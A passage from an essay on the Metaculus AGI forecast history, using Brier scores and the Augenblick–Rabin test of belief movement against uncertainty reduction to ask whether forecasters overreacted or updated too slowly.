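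Some readers of Leong's post suspected hype in March 2023. The commenter titotal predicted a bubble like the dot-com boom and no AGI for at least ten years. Guy Raveh thought the Metaculus dates were no more informative than a coin toss between two periods. Vasco Grilo replied with the site's Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Six months before the answer was known, the community's forecasts scored 0.127 on 777 questions of all kinds but 0.240 on 21 questions about AI. A year ahead, they scored 0.254 on 13 AI questions.

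There are very few of these scores, and they may look bad because the AI questions were harder. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is close to 0.25 when p is near 50%. Poor accuracy also wouldn't show whether people had revised their forecasts too much or too little.

The main reply is that one series with a handful of turns can't establish either half of the criticism. The weak median moved earlier in 2020, later in 2021, earlier until spring 2023, later until autumn 2024, and so on. Any jagged line alternates when divided at its turning points, so this pattern doesn't establish repeated overreaction and correction. The passage of time alone could account for much of the movement toward later dates. The steep fall of 2022 may mean that forecasters had been too slow, that they received unusually strong news, or that different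 people joined.

A bad starting point can also look like slow revision. Someone who began in 2020 with too little confidence in neural networks could have responded correctly to every later result and still given AGI dates that look far too late today.

### A test of revisions

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a formal way to check whether people revise their beliefs too much, without deciding what each piece of news should have meant to them. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who change their minds should on average end up surer of the answer.

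For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

On the strong question, one can add an earlier reading to the three in the table. The quartiles of 22 February 2025 imply a 52% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The chance therefore went from 52% to 37%, 36% and 51%. The movement is

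0.154² + 0.005² + 0.142² ≈ 0.044,

while the uncertainty was about 0.25 at both ends. Forecasters changed their minds twice by about 15 points and ended up no surer than before, which is the pattern that the test associates with overreaction.

This is far too little data for a verdict. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement is at least 3, roughly 70 times the amount here. A question that starts near 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 over its whole life, so reaching 3 would take the complete histories of about a dozen such questions. For a single question that starts at 50%, the strictest limit they prove is about 2.07, which a consistent forecaster's movement would exceed less than 5% of the time. They believe the true limit is closer to 1.31, which would still take about 65 swings like the one in 2026 to reach.

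Proving that forecasters were too slow before 2022 is even harder. Augenblick and Rabin show that too little movement in a single series is never enough to reject consistency. In their example, a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe. As the days pass without one, an observer correctly raises his chance from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, which add up to almost no movement by their measure. People who miss news altogether also pass the test, so it wouldn't catch forecasters who never returned to the question after GPT-3.

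Larger datasets give some support to the suspicion that forecasters overreact in general. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to about 3,400 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The same people tended to move their forecasts too much in both halves of the year. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied it to Americans' expectations of their own wages and found movement more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. Metaculus forecasters probably resemble the geopolitical volunteers more than the other two groups.

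Both halves of the criticism could be true at once. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters do the same, they would have underreacted to real breakthroughs and overreacted to ordinary releases. Checking this requires first deciding which releases were strong evidence, which can't be determined from the medians.

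Nobody appears to have published such a test on the two AGI questions. It could be run on the full history of the forecast curves, preferably together with many other AI questions, but changes in who was forecasting would still add movement. Two separate groups of today's size would typically differ by about three points. If each month's reading came from a new group, that noise alone would add about 0.065 to the movement over six years, a quarter of the total expected over the life of a question that starts near 50%. Successive readings share many forecasters, so the true figure is lower, but the early crowds were smaller and noisier. An excess of 20%, as among the geopolitical volunteers, could therefore appear on Metaculus even if every forecaster revised perfectly.
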